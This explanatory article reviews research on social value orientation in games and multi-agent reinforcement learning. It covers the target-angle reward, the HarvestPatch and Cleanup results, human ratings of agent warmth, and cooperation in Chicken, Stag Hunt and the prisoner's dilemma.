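| Both drivers' angle | Each moves | Shortfall | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.33 m | 0.33 m | 0.222 |
| 45° | 0.40 m | 0.20 m | 0.200 |
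| 80.5° | 0.47 m | 0.07 m | 0.222 |
| Just below 90° | 0.50 m | 0.00 m | 0.250 |

Raising the angle from 0° to 45° helps because each driver starts to count the other's share of the shortfall. Beyond 45°, each gives too little weight to what they lose by moving, and above 80.5° they do worse than two selfish drivers.

Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, analyse the general class of two-player games with quadratic costs like these. They compare the equilibrium for any pair of angles between 0° and 90° with a selfish equilibrium, in which each player minimises only their own cost, and an altruistic one, in which each minimises only the other's. In each of several directions, the players' actions move this fraction of the way from the selfish equilibrium to the altruistic one:

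t ÷ (λ + t)

Here t increases with the players' concern for each other, and equals √2 × tan θ when both have the same angle. λ depends on the costs and on how the players' levels of concern compare. If λ is positive, the fraction rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. If λ is negative, the equilibrium actions grow without limit as t approaches −λ, where the denominator is zero.

Calderone and Oishi found two critical orientation angles in an example where two vehicles with equal angles cross paths. They are about 38° and 57°, on either side of the supposedly ideal 45°. At 22.5° the vehicles moved much as selfish ones would, but near the critical angles their trajectories became erratic. A small error in an estimated angle could then cause a large error in the prediction.

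This happens partly because the benefit to each vehicle in the example grows with the square of the distance between them. Each extra metre is worth more than the last, so when one vehicle moves away, the other has more reason to do the same. Concern for the other vehicle strengthens this feedback. Real drivers gain little from extra distance once they are safe, and lane boundaries limit how far they can go.

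However, Calderone and Oishi also found unlimited actions in simpler games where each player's cost has an ordinary minimum. The problem cannot arise in these games when the two angles add up to 90°, because both players then minimise the same weighted sum of their costs. For example, a driver at 30° and one at 60° both give the first driver's cost about 1.7 times the weight of the second's. An engineer therefore can't judge whether an angle is safe for an automated car without considering the other driver's angle and the costs of the manoeuvre.

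Engineers can also assign angles to the simulated drivers around an automated car, to test the car against different kinds of people. Tian and colleagues generate such traffic from recorded scenes. *Generative Modeling for Adversarial Lane-Change Scenarios* (2025) describes driving as more antagonistic as the angle approaches −90°. At −90°, a driver would give no weight to their own outcome and accept any loss to make the other driver worse off. Such a driver may be useful for a stress test, but is a poor model of ordinary competitive drivers, who want to get ahead.

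## Training groups of agents with different orientations

Engineers give simulated drivers a range of orientation angles because real drivers differ. In 2020, McKee and colleagues asked whether a range of angles also helps artificial agents learn to cooperate. They trained some populations in which every agent had the same angle and others in which the angles varied. They then compared how many points the agents earned and how evenly they shared them.

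### The target-angle penalty

Each agent had a target for how its own reward should compare with the other agents' rewards. The comparison takes the form of a reward angle:

reward angle = arctan(others' average reward ÷ own reward)

This angle is 0° if the others earn nothing, 45° if the agent earns exactly the others' average, and 90° if the agent itself earns nothing. The agent learns from the reward

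U = r − w × |target angle − reward angle|

Here r is the number of points the agent has just earned in the game, and w sets the size of the penalty for missing the target. An agent earns nothing in most steps, so the angle is calculated from rewards smoothed over time.

Suppose an agent with a target of 75° picks an apple worth 1 point and has recently earned twice the others' average. Its reward angle is 26.6°, which is 48.4°, or 0.845 radians, below the target. With w = 0.2, the penalty is 0.17 and U is 0.83 if the formula uses radians. If it uses degrees, the penalty is 9.7 and U is −8.7.

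McKee and colleagues do not state the unit, but radians are much more likely. They chose the spreads of their angles as fractions of π, and arctangent functions in programming languages normally return radians. The size of the penalty also suggests radians. In degrees, an agent that missed its target by 1° throughout a 1,000-step episode would lose 200 points. Agents in the most productive populations in that game seem to have averaged only about 52 points, so the game's own points would hardly have mattered. In radians, the same miss would lose the agent 3.5 points.

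The penalty gives the angles a somewhat different meaning than they have in questionnaires. An agent with a target of 0° loses a little whenever the others earn more, so it is slightly competitive, whereas a true individualist would be indifferent. An agent with a target of 45° avoids the penalty by earning the same as the others' average, however little that is, because the angle depends only on the ratio between the two. An agent with a target of 90° still gets the full point for every apple it picks, though picking it may increase the penalty.

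### HarvestPatch and Cleanup

In HarvestPatch, five agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they pick. The apples grow in separate patches, and a picked apple regrows faster when more apples remain nearby. Once an agent picks the last apple in a patch, nothing grows there again. An agent that finds a patch's last apple can pick it for 1 point or leave it so that the patch can recover, but another agent may then pick it.

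HarvestPatch requires restraint, while in Cleanup an agent has to leave the orchard and clean the river before more apples will grow. In both games, agents can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the agent firing it and 50 points from any agent it hits. Each agent sees only part of the map.

Each population had 30 agents, which learned separately. The program drew five of them at random for each episode, so the groups kept changing. For each game, McKee and colleagues trained 12 uniform populations, four for each target of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, 16 for each mean of 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°, drawing the targets from normal distributions with standard deviations between 5.6° and 11.3°.

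They set w to 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup, the values that gave uniform altruists the highest total. Any bias from this choice would favour the uniform altruists.

### Total points and equality

The table shows the average results at the end of training. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so a score of 1 means that all agents earned the same and 0 means that one agent earned everything.

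| Population | HarvestPatch points | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup points | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
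| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

The agents with a target of 0° fired their beams so often at first that they lost points overall. They soon learned to stop, but they never learned to spare the last apples or clean the river reliably. In Cleanup, populations with an average target of 45° or less earned almost nothing, so their equality scores mean little.

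Uniform altruists did much better than the other uniform populations in both games. But in Cleanup, the mixed populations with a mean orientation of 75° earned more than three times as much as the altruists, and their rewards were far more evenly distributed. In HarvestPatch, these mixed populations earned about a quarter less than the altruists, but their rewards were again much more equal.

The totals seem to cover all 30 agents, not just the five in an episode. The mixed populations in Cleanup averaged 453 points, or 15.1 per agent if divided by 30, which is close to the median of 14.4 per agent that McKee and colleagues report for these populations. The totals may therefore not be directly comparable with those of later studies, which often report the points for a single group.

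### Workers and earners

The altruists in HarvestPatch had an equality score of 0.29. That is roughly the score they would have had if 9 of the 30 had shared all the points equally, getting about 170 points each, and the other 21 had earned nothing. The altruists had divided into many agents that supported the group and a few that collected the rewards. McKee and colleagues hadn't expected this result, but a small game shows how it can arise. The row player's points are listed first.

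| | Other cleans | Other harvests |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **Harvest** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both players care only about the other's points. Cleaning is then never worse than harvesting, and it is better if the other player harvests, because that player gets 4 points instead of 1. But if both clean, nobody picks the apples and both get nothing, whereas they would earn 4 points in total if one acted selfishly.

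Kelley and Thibaut described this problem in 1978, in a passage that McKee and colleagues quote. They noted that when one person tries to maximise a partner's outcome, the partner often does better by following their own given payoffs than by being equally generous. Two altruists therefore need a way to decide which of them will accept the benefits.

The target-angle penalty also helps keep the roles fixed once they exist. If one agent in a group of five altruists earns all the points, the four workers have a reward angle of 90°, which is their target, so they would incur a penalty if they started picking apples. The earner has a reward angle of 0° and incurs the full penalty. Picking fewer apples would not raise its angle while the others still earned nothing, so it does best to keep picking. A worker would gain by changing roles only if it could pick enough apples to outweigh the penalty,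 which is at most 0.31 points per step in HarvestPatch if the formula uses radians.

McKee and colleagues regard this specialisation as a failure to learn a general policy, because a worker keeps working even when the rest of the group changes completely. They also point out that researchers who look only at total points would miss it. The uniformly altruistic populations earned the most total points in HarvestPatch.

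A similar split appeared in a recent experiment that used no target angle. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained five agents in their version of Cleanup. In one condition, they rewarded each agent for the others' average gains as well as its own. This condition produced the most apples, 1,530 per episode, but the poorest agent earned nothing. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning.

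Agents can therefore divide into workers and earners without the penalty. However, the same five agents met in every episode, so this experiment does not show whether they would keep these roles with different partners. A version of the agents that was averse to inequality shared the apples and the cleaning almost equally and produced about 12 per cent fewer apples.

### What agents with higher targets did

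To see how the target affected behaviour, McKee and colleagues watched one successful mixed population in each game for 100 episodes. Both populations had a mean target of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. The slopes below are probably per degree, since slopes this small would have no visible effect if they were per radian.

| Game | Behaviour | Slope | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | Leaving last apples unpicked | 0.0065 | 0.006 |
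| HarvestPatch | Keeping away from other agents | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| Cleanup | Amount of pollution cleaned | 1.68 | 0.001 |
| Cleanup | Apples still in view when leaving to clean | 0.028 | < 0.001 |

In HarvestPatch, agents with higher target angles were better at leaving the last apple in a patch. The maximum score for this is 1, for an agent that never takes a last apple before the final step, and scores were about 0.065 higher for each 10° increase in the target angle. These agents also kept farther from the others, which protects the apples because several agents in one patch can quickly strip it.

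In Cleanup, agents with a target 10° higher cleaned about 17 more units of pollution per episode. Agents with higher targets also tended to leave for the river while they could still see apples. An agent following its short-term interest would pick those apples first and clean only when the orchard was nearly empty. By leaving early to clean, the more generous agents kept the apples growing.

The reward angles rose faster than the targets. When two agents' targets differed by 10°, their reward angles differed by about 15° in HarvestPatch and 21° in Cleanup. Agents with lower targets therefore took a larger share of the points than the difference in targets would suggest. This may be because small differences in targets help determine which agents work and which harvest. In both games, agents were also somewhat more selfish than their targets specified.

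These results show that the target influenced what the agents learned, including in ways that the designers had not written into the reward. But they come from one population per game, and about two-thirds of the agents would have had targets between 67.5° and 82.5°. We can therefore use them to compare fairly generous agents with very generous ones, but not to predict how an agent at 20° would behave in the same population.

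### Did diversity help?

McKee and colleagues concluded that agents in mixed populations learn more general and more successful policies. For their main test, they compared the median agent's points, which stay low if a few agents earn nearly everything. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones (p < 0.001). In Cleanup, it was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones (p = 0.020).

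However, the mixed and uniform populations also had different average targets. The uniform ones were at 0°, 45° or 90°, while the mixed ones had means from 15° to 75°. Both sets average 45° overall, but the comparison is still unfair because a few degrees can matter a great deal. In Cleanup, the mixed populations with a mean of 75° earned 86 per cent of all the points that mixed populations earned. Nobody trained a uniform population at 75°, and one might have done just as well.

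The two sets share only one average, 45°. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations at this average earned 764.1 points and the uniform ones 665.9, but the mixed populations' scores varied so much (standard deviation 236.3) that the difference could easily be due to chance. In Cleanup, both kinds of population failed almost completely. The fairest comparison available therefore gives little support to the claim that diversity helps.

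Another way to test the effect of diversity is to compare mixed populations with wider and narrower spreads of targets. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread seemed to raise the median slightly, but mainly when the mean was already high (p = 0.030 for the interaction). The same interaction was not significant in Cleanup (p = 0.30). One modest result from two games is weak evidence that diversity has an effect, but the standard deviations covered too narrow a range to provide strong evidence against one.

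*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) filled part of the gap. It rebuilt several of these games in faster software and used the same target-angle penalty, with uniform targets at five angles. The table shows the total points in three games. Harvest: Open is similar to HarvestPatch. In Coins, two agents collect coins in two colours, and each harms the other by taking coins of the other's colour.

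| Target | Clean Up | Harvest: Open | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.02 | 79.71 | 11.81 |
| 22.5° | 0.06 | 68.96 | 60.38 |
| 45° | 50.58 | 68.28 | 160.43 |
| 67.5° | 1,060.25 | 238.40 | 162.25 |
| 90° | 1,410.53 | 254.54 | 162.46 |

In Clean Up, the total rose steeply between 45° and 67.5°, although all the agents had the same target. The mixed populations in the 2020 study had improved over much the same range, so a good part of their success probably came from higher targets. But altruists did best here, while in 2020 the mixed populations with a mean of 75° did better than altruists. Diversity may explain that difference, or it may come from changes in the learning algorithm, the maps and the value of w. Guo and colleagues report no equality scores for these runs, so the altruists may again have divided into workers and earners.

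In the other games, the effect of a target on cooperation varied. In Coins, agents with a target of 45° earned nearly as much as altruists, perhaps because cooperating only requires leaving some coins alone, and nobody has to volunteer for work that earns no reward. In Harvest: Open, agents with a target of 45° did slightly worse than those with a target of 0°. Guo and colleagues also observed that altruistic agents in the Harvest games may leave apples for each other and pick too few.

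Experiments with a different reward, in which agents exchange part of what they earn, provided further evidence that an intermediate level of concern can work without diversity. In Clean Up, agents that all had the same orientation earned 1,780 points when another agent's point counted half as much as their own, but only 970 when the two counted equally. One likely reason is that an agent that receives everyone's rewards learns more slowly which of its own actions helped.

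The 2020 experiment also did not directly test whether the agents' policies were general. The median shows whether most agents did well with their training partners, but a general policy should also work with unfamiliar ones. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* by putting agents from different populations together. Agents from larger populations varied more in their behavior, which helped them in a cooking game and in Capture the Flag but did not affect their scores in HarvestPatch.

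This is a reason not to assume that diversity helps, though the diversity in those tests came from the number of agents and not from their orientations. In a separate experiment in HarvestPatch, the same researchers estimated how often two agents from a population would choose different actions in the same situation. Populations with mixed targets varied significantly more than populations without any targets, while those with uniform targets did not. Mixed targets therefore produced more varied behaviour, but the researchers did not report whether those agents did better with unfamiliar partners. Testing this would require training uniform and mixed populations with the same average target and comparing how they do with such partners.

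### Learning without seeing others' rewards

An agent can calculate its reward angle only if it knows what the others have earned. A simulation can supply this information, but a person or another company's machine would not normally reveal how much they valued each result. Mohamed and colleagues therefore had each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it saw and did. The agent then applied the same method of prediction to what the others saw and did, to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

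Mohamed and colleagues tested this with several social preferences, including a form of orientation that uses the angle to weight rewards in a sum instead of as a target. In Clean Up, agents that used estimates produced about as much as agents that saw the true rewards. The estimates worked less well for orientation in a game where some agents must give up 1 point to open a door for others, who gain 10. When the estimates were added to the reward in that game, agents with an orientation reached about half the best possible total. The researchers attribute this partly to their tuning, which had selected a low weight for the social part of the reward.

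The method also assumes that others value things as the agent does. In another test, two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1. The agents that used estimates still shared the rewards more evenly than those that saw the true rewards, but none of them learned to give more apples to those who valued them more.

### Agents with human partners

To test whether people respond to an agent's orientation, McKee, Bai and Fiske had 501 people in the United States play Coins with agents (*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, 2022). A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If players pick up both colours equally often, their combined score averages zero.

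The agents had orientation angles of 0° or 45°. For this study, the researchers replaced the target-angle penalty with a weighted sum of the two players' rewards. With this reward, taking coins of the other player's colour stops being worthwhile above 26.6°. As expected, the 45° agents learned to leave the other player's coins and the 0° agents did not. The researchers also made a second version of each agent that moved at random half the time, to make it look less competent.

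In the first two studies, each person played 12 one-minute rounds with the four agents, rated them after each round and compared them in pairs. The second study added 2 points to every payoff so nobody could lose points. The third study kept the second's payoffs, but each person played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Participants earned money for their points in all three studies. The table gives their average ratings of the agents' warmth, on a five-point scale that seems to run from 0 to 4.

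| Study | Participants | 0° agents | 45° agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | 0.75 | 2.52 |
| Second | 99 | 0.79 | 2.48 |
| Third | 301 | 0.79 | 2.14 |

People saw the 45° agents as much warmer, although they had only the agents' movements to judge by. But warmth ratings reflect more than orientation. In the first two studies, people rated the agents that moved at random as slightly warmer, even though random movement does not change an agent's orientation. A selfish agent that moves at random does, however, take fewer of the other player's coins.

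People preferred both 45° agents to both 0° agents. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the one that moved at random, which makes sense if they wanted to keep their coins. More surprisingly, when warmth was equal, people liked an agent less if they thought it more competent. This effect was smaller but still present after the researchers accounted for participants' scores. In the third study, perceived competence had no clear effect on whether people chose to play with the agent again.

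In the third study, each extra point of warmth multiplied the odds that a participant would choose to play again by 2.1, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 68 per cent. In all three studies, ratings of warmth and competence predicted people's preferences better than their scores did. The ratings may partly reflect the preferences, since people may call a partner warm because they enjoyed the round. The choice of partner in the third study is better evidence than a stated preference, because it affected how much participants could earn.

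Some participants felt guilty about taking coins from the 45° agents, and one called such an agent "too nice". The researchers did not include an altruistic agent, which might have made participants feel guiltier or encouraged them to exploit it more. They also trained each agent only with copies of itself, so the study can't show whether training in a mixed population makes an agent a better partner for people, which was one of the hopes behind the 2020 experiment.

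## Orientation in games other than the prisoner's dilemma

In Cleanup, HarvestPatch and Coins, as in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains in the short run by acting selfishly whatever the others do. In some other mixed-motive games, such as Chicken and Stag Hunt, even a selfish player's best move depends on what the other player does. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained agents with different orientation angles in both games, as well as in a prisoner's dilemma and a five-player game called Externality Mushrooms. They then tested whether a selfish agent that had practised with these varied partners would do better with strangers.

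In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each can swerve (cooperating) or keep going (defecting), and both do worst if neither swerves. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together (cooperating), but each can catch a hare alone (defecting).

| Game | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

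### Two meanings of 45°

The agents learned from the weighted-sum reward that McKee and colleagues had used in their 2022 study with human partners. This reward is cos(angle) times the agent's own reward plus sin(angle) times the others' average reward.

This reward and the target-angle penalty can favour different outcomes for the same prosocial agent. Suppose an agent with a target angle of 45° can choose between 9 points for itself and 3 for the other player, or 5 points each. The weighted sum is 8.5 for the first division and 7.1 for the second, so it favours the larger total. The penalty favours the equal split, which matches the target exactly, while the unequal one misses it by 26.6°.

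Whether an agent trained with the penalty would choose equality depends on how quickly it earns points. With the weight of 0.2 that McKee and colleagues used in HarvestPatch, and angles in radians, an agent that misses its target by 26.6° loses 0.09 points per step. If it earned the 9 points in one step, it would still prefer them to 5. But if it earned them over 100 steps, the penalties would total 9.3 and leave it slightly below zero. Agents in the most productive HarvestPatch populations earned about 5 points per 100 steps, so the penalty could easily outweigh the points.

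The rewards also differ at 0° and 90°, where only the weighted sum produces a true individualist and a true altruist. Results from the 2020 and 2023 experiments are therefore not directly comparable, even at the same angles.

### What each angle should do

The spatial games come from *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a collection of games for testing how agents cope with unfamiliar partners. In the three two-player games, players walk around a map and collect green resources, which stand for cooperating, and red ones, which stand for defecting. When one player hits the other with a beam, the game compares what they hold. A player with five green resources and one red one counts as cooperating with probability five-sixths, and each player receives the expected payoff. Both then start again with one resource of each colour, so neither can play a pure strategy.

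The threshold formulas for the angle show how Chicken and Stag Hunt differ from the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 points and makes the other lose 1, so cooperating is the better reply only above 63.4°. Cooperating with a defector gains the player 2 points and gives the other 5, so it is the better reply above −21.8°. Cooperation is dominant only above 63.4°, and between the two thresholds a player should do the opposite of what the other does.

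In Stag Hunt, joining another hunter gives the player 2 more points and the other hunter 4 more, which is worthwhile for anyone with an orientation above −26.6°. A player who hunts alone gives up 2 points without helping the other player, who gets 2 either way. No angle below 90° therefore makes hunting the better reply to a player who won't hunt, and at 90° the player is indifferent.

Since players hold mixtures of resources, the best reply depends on the green share of the other player's inventory. If θ is the agent's angle, it should cooperate in Chicken when that share is below

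(2 + 5 tan θ) ÷ (4 + 4 tan θ)

and in Stag Hunt when it is above

1 ÷ (2 + 2 tan θ)

The next table applies these formulas, and the corresponding one for the prisoner's dilemma, to the four angles that Madhushani and colleagues used. It treats each encounter separately.

| Angle | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken: cooperate if green share is | Stag Hunt: cooperate if green share is |
|---|---|---|---|
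| −15° | Defect | Below 23% | Above 68% |
| 0° | Defect | Below 50% | Above 50% |
| 60° | Cooperate | Below 98% | Above 18% |
| 75° | Cooperate | Any | Above 11% |

An agent at 60° is just below the 63.4° threshold in Chicken, so in theory it should defect on a pure cooperator. But in the spatial version, the other player would need about 40 green resources for every red one before defecting became worthwhile, so the agents at 60° and 75° should both cooperate almost always.

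### What the agents learned

Madhushani and colleagues trained one agent at each of the four angles, and repeated the training three times. Each agent played a copy of itself in half the episodes and another agent from the population in the other half. For comparison, they trained four purely selfish agents in the same way.

In all three games, agents with higher angles behaved more cooperatively, while the four selfish agents collected the two colours in similar proportions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents with different angles learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of their partner, which agrees with the table. In Chicken, some agents mostly cooperated and others mostly defected. This makes sense because a selfish agent does best by defecting against partners who nearly always cooperate.

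The Stag Hunt result is harder to predict from the payoffs. The population again contained both cooperators and defectors, although even the agent at −15° would have done better by hunting with a committed hunter. Some agents may not have learned this because they played against copies of themselves, and an agent that doesn't hunt gains nothing by starting to hunt if its copy still doesn't.

The average mix of resources directly measures how cooperative an agent is, but it doesn't show whether the agent adapts to its partner.

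In Externality Mushrooms, five players choose what to eat. The table gives the points from each of the three useful kinds.

| Mushroom | Points to the eater | Points to each other player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |

A fourth kind, orange, takes 0.1 points from the eater and has a 25 per cent chance of destroying each red mushroom. Eating green or blue mushrooms helps more of the valuable ones grow, but the eater can't move while digesting them.

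The number of players changes what an angle means. The weighted sum uses the average of the other four players' rewards, so at 45° an agent values a point for any one of them at a quarter of a point for itself. It should prefer a red mushroom to a blue one, even though the blue is worth three times as much to the group. If only immediate points are considered, blue becomes the best choice above 53.1°. To count everyone's points equally, an agent in a group of five needs an angle of 76.0°.

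Madhushani and colleagues trained agents at −15°, 0°, 60°, 75° and 90° in this game. Agents with high angles ate more green and blue mushrooms, as the calculation predicts, while those with low or negative angles ate red and even orange ones. Spite can explain eating an orange mushroom. For an agent at −15°, losing 0.1 points is worthwhile if the others lose more than 0.37 points each on average. That would happen if the map had about six red mushrooms that the others would otherwise have eaten.

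### Training a selfish agent with varied partners

In the second stage, Madhushani and colleagues stopped training these agents and used them as practice partners for a new agent, which learned only from its own points. They trained other new agents with the selfish population instead. Each new agent's neural network had a memory, so it could learn to work out how a partner was playing and respond.

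In Stag Hunt, the agent that practised with varied partners learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. The agent that practised with selfish partners always defected, because none of its partners cooperated. In Chicken, the agent that practised with varied partners learned to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors. The agent that practised with selfish partners mixed the two moves in a way that did not depend much on its partner.

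In the prisoner's dilemma, the new agents defected against everyone, whichever population they had trained with. Defecting is a selfish agent's best reply both to a partner who always cooperates and to one who always defects, so the agent gains nothing by telling them apart.

Adding more angles would probably not have helped, because agents with different preferences don't necessarily play different strategies. An agent at 25° in this prisoner's dilemma should do the opposite of what its partner does, so a selfish partner would again do best by defecting. The new agent needed partners who would retaliate, or who would stop defecting when it cooperated.

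*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) supports this explanation. Agents in the study learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, without being rewarded for their partners' points, after training with a mixture of other learning agents and simple fixed strategies. The varied opponents gave them a reason to identify a partner's strategy during an episode and respond to it. Partners could then learn to exploit these responses, but when two exploitative agents met, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

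Training an agent with partners who call for different replies may not be enough to make it adapt to each one. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports that an agent trained with a whole population often learns one fixed, general policy, especially as the population grows. Its method groups partners by behaviour and trains a specialist for each group. When the program meets a stranger, it estimates which group the stranger belongs to and uses the matching specialist.

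### Scores with unfamiliar partners

Madhushani and colleagues tested the new agents with partners they had not met in training. Each two-player game had ten test scenarios, with partners ranging from constant cooperators to a player who defects until the agent retaliates and then plays tit-for-tat. In each scenario, the best of the agents compared scored 1 and the worst scored 0. The table gives the averages over all scenarios.

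| Game | Practised with varied agents | Practised with selfish agents | Selfish, without the second stage | Trained on the test partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.988 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.958 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 | 1.000 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 | 0.900 |

Practice with varied partners gave the best result only in Stag Hunt, where the lead was 0.02. In the other three games, the agent trained this way did worse than an ordinary selfish agent from the first stage. The Stag Hunt lead is weak evidence that varied partners help, because the new agents' scores in the prisoner's dilemma differed by up to 0.08 although they all appeared to follow the same policy of constant defection. Madhushani and colleagues could not explain this difference.

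In Externality Mushrooms, practising with earlier, less skilled versions of the partners as well as the finished ones made a much bigger difference, raising the score to 0.764 for the varied partners and 0.846 for the selfish ones. A range of skill seems to have helped more in this game than a range of orientations.

The averages combine scenarios that require very different behaviour. The next table shows what simple strategies would earn per round against several of the test partners, assuming pure moves and 50 rounds. In Chicken, the "opposite" strategy defects when the partner cooperates and cooperates when the partner defects.

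| Test partner | Prisoner's dilemma: always defect | Prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat | Chicken: opposite | Chicken: always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 5.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| Always defects | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 1.08 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| Defects for good after one defection | 1.08 | 3.00 | 2.06 | 3.00 |
| Defects for good after two defections | 1.16 | 3.00 | 2.12 | 3.00 |
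| Cooperates three times, then defects | 1.24 | 1.10 | 2.18 | 2.06 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, constant defection clearly beats an unconditional cooperator but forgoes nearly 2 points a round against partners who reciprocate. Agapiou and colleagues recommend cooperating first, retaliating if necessary, and showing some forgiveness to partners who defect by accident.

In Chicken, playing the opposite of the partner's current move works well with tit-for-tat. The two players take turns defecting and average 3.5 points each, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. But the strategy does badly against partners that respond to one defection by defecting in every later round. An agent can therefore learn to respond to its partner's current move and still lose points, because it hasn't learned how its own move affects the partner's later ones.

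Madhushani and colleagues explain the Chicken scores differently. The agents trained with selfish partners happened to suit test partners who cooperated about 40 per cent of the time. The agent trained with varied partners did better against unconditional cooperators, but most scenarios involved partners who defected more often.

### Why concern for others helps in a Stag Hunt

Madhushani and colleagues used agents that cared about others to train a selfish one. Earlier, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) found in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that an agent could earn more for itself by caring about its partner. This may seem to conflict with the calculation that no angle below 90° justifies hunting alone.

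In their model, each agent has a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, chooses the better reply, and updates the belief after seeing what the partner did. If α is the weight on the partner's reward and 1 − α the weight on its own, an agent should hunt when it thinks the chance is at least

[(P − S) − α(T − S)] ÷ (R + P − S − T)

With the Stag Hunt payoffs used by Madhushani and colleagues, a selfish agent needs a 50 per cent chance that its partner will hunt before hunting is worthwhile. An agent that weighs both rewards equally (α = 0.5, or 45°) needs only a 25 per cent chance. It has more reason to hunt because staying away when its partner hunts would deprive the partner of 4 points and lose the agent 2.

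Suppose each agent's initial belief that the other will hunt is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. If both start above their thresholds, they will hunt, see each other hunt, and continue. If both start below, neither will hunt. If only one starts above its threshold, the result depends on how quickly each agent updates its belief.

| Pair | Sure to end up hunting | Sure not to hunt | Depends on learning |
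|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 0° | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| One at 0°, one at 45° | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Both at 45° | 56.25% | 6.25% | 37.5% |

Caring about the partner therefore helps by making the agent willing to hunt on weaker evidence that the partner will join in, although hunting is still not the better reply to every move. A selfish partner who sees the agent hunt can then gain 2 points by hunting too, which also gives the agent 4 points instead of 2.

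Peysakhovich and Lerer also prove that an agent with enough concern for the other player should hunt regardless of what its partner does. The required weight is (P − S) ÷ (T − S). In the Stag Hunt above, this is 1, or 90°, which agrees with the earlier calculation. The required weight falls below 1 if T is greater than P, because hunting alone then raises the other player's payoff. With T = 3 and the other payoffs unchanged, it is two-thirds, or 63.4°.

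In one test, learning agents played stag hunts in which each agent earned 2 for hunting together (R) and 1 for not hunting (T and P), while the penalty for hunting alone varied. Selfish pairs often failed to hunt together. Making one agent value its partner's payoff as much as its own helped almost as much as doing so for both, though neither change guaranteed coordination.

Concern for others was less effective in larger groups. When five agents formed a star, with one central agent connected to each of the others, making only the central agent care about the others could greatly improve the chance that everyone hunted. When every agent was connected to every other, one caring agent had little influence. In another game, five agents chose how much effort to put into a project whose success depended on the lowest effort, and they coordinated poorly even when all of them cared about the others.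 Extra effort in this game helps nobody unless everyone else is already contributing more, so concern for others gives an agent little reason to raise its effort first.

In games on a small grid, the effect also depended on what agents were likely to discover by accident. In one game, picking a young plant gave the picker 1 point, while picking a mature one gave both players 2. If one agent waited, the other could easily discover that waiting earned more points, so a single caring agent helped. In another game, a stag chased the nearest agent and injured anyone who met it alone. The chased agent usually touched the stag before its partner arrived, and so learned to avoid the stag. One caring agent therefore made little difference.

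Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that an agent that cares about others may do worse than a selfish one if its partner can't adapt, or if the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a partner who learns that the agent will hunt has a reason to join it, whereas a selfish partner in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to exploit an agent it expects to cooperate. Concern for others can also slow learning by making an agent's rewards more variable.

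More recent work has found ways to reach the better Stag Hunt outcome without giving agents any concern for others. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), agents took account of how their behaviour would affect their partner's learning. The share of starting points from which both learned to hunt stag rose from 27.0 to 42.6 per cent.

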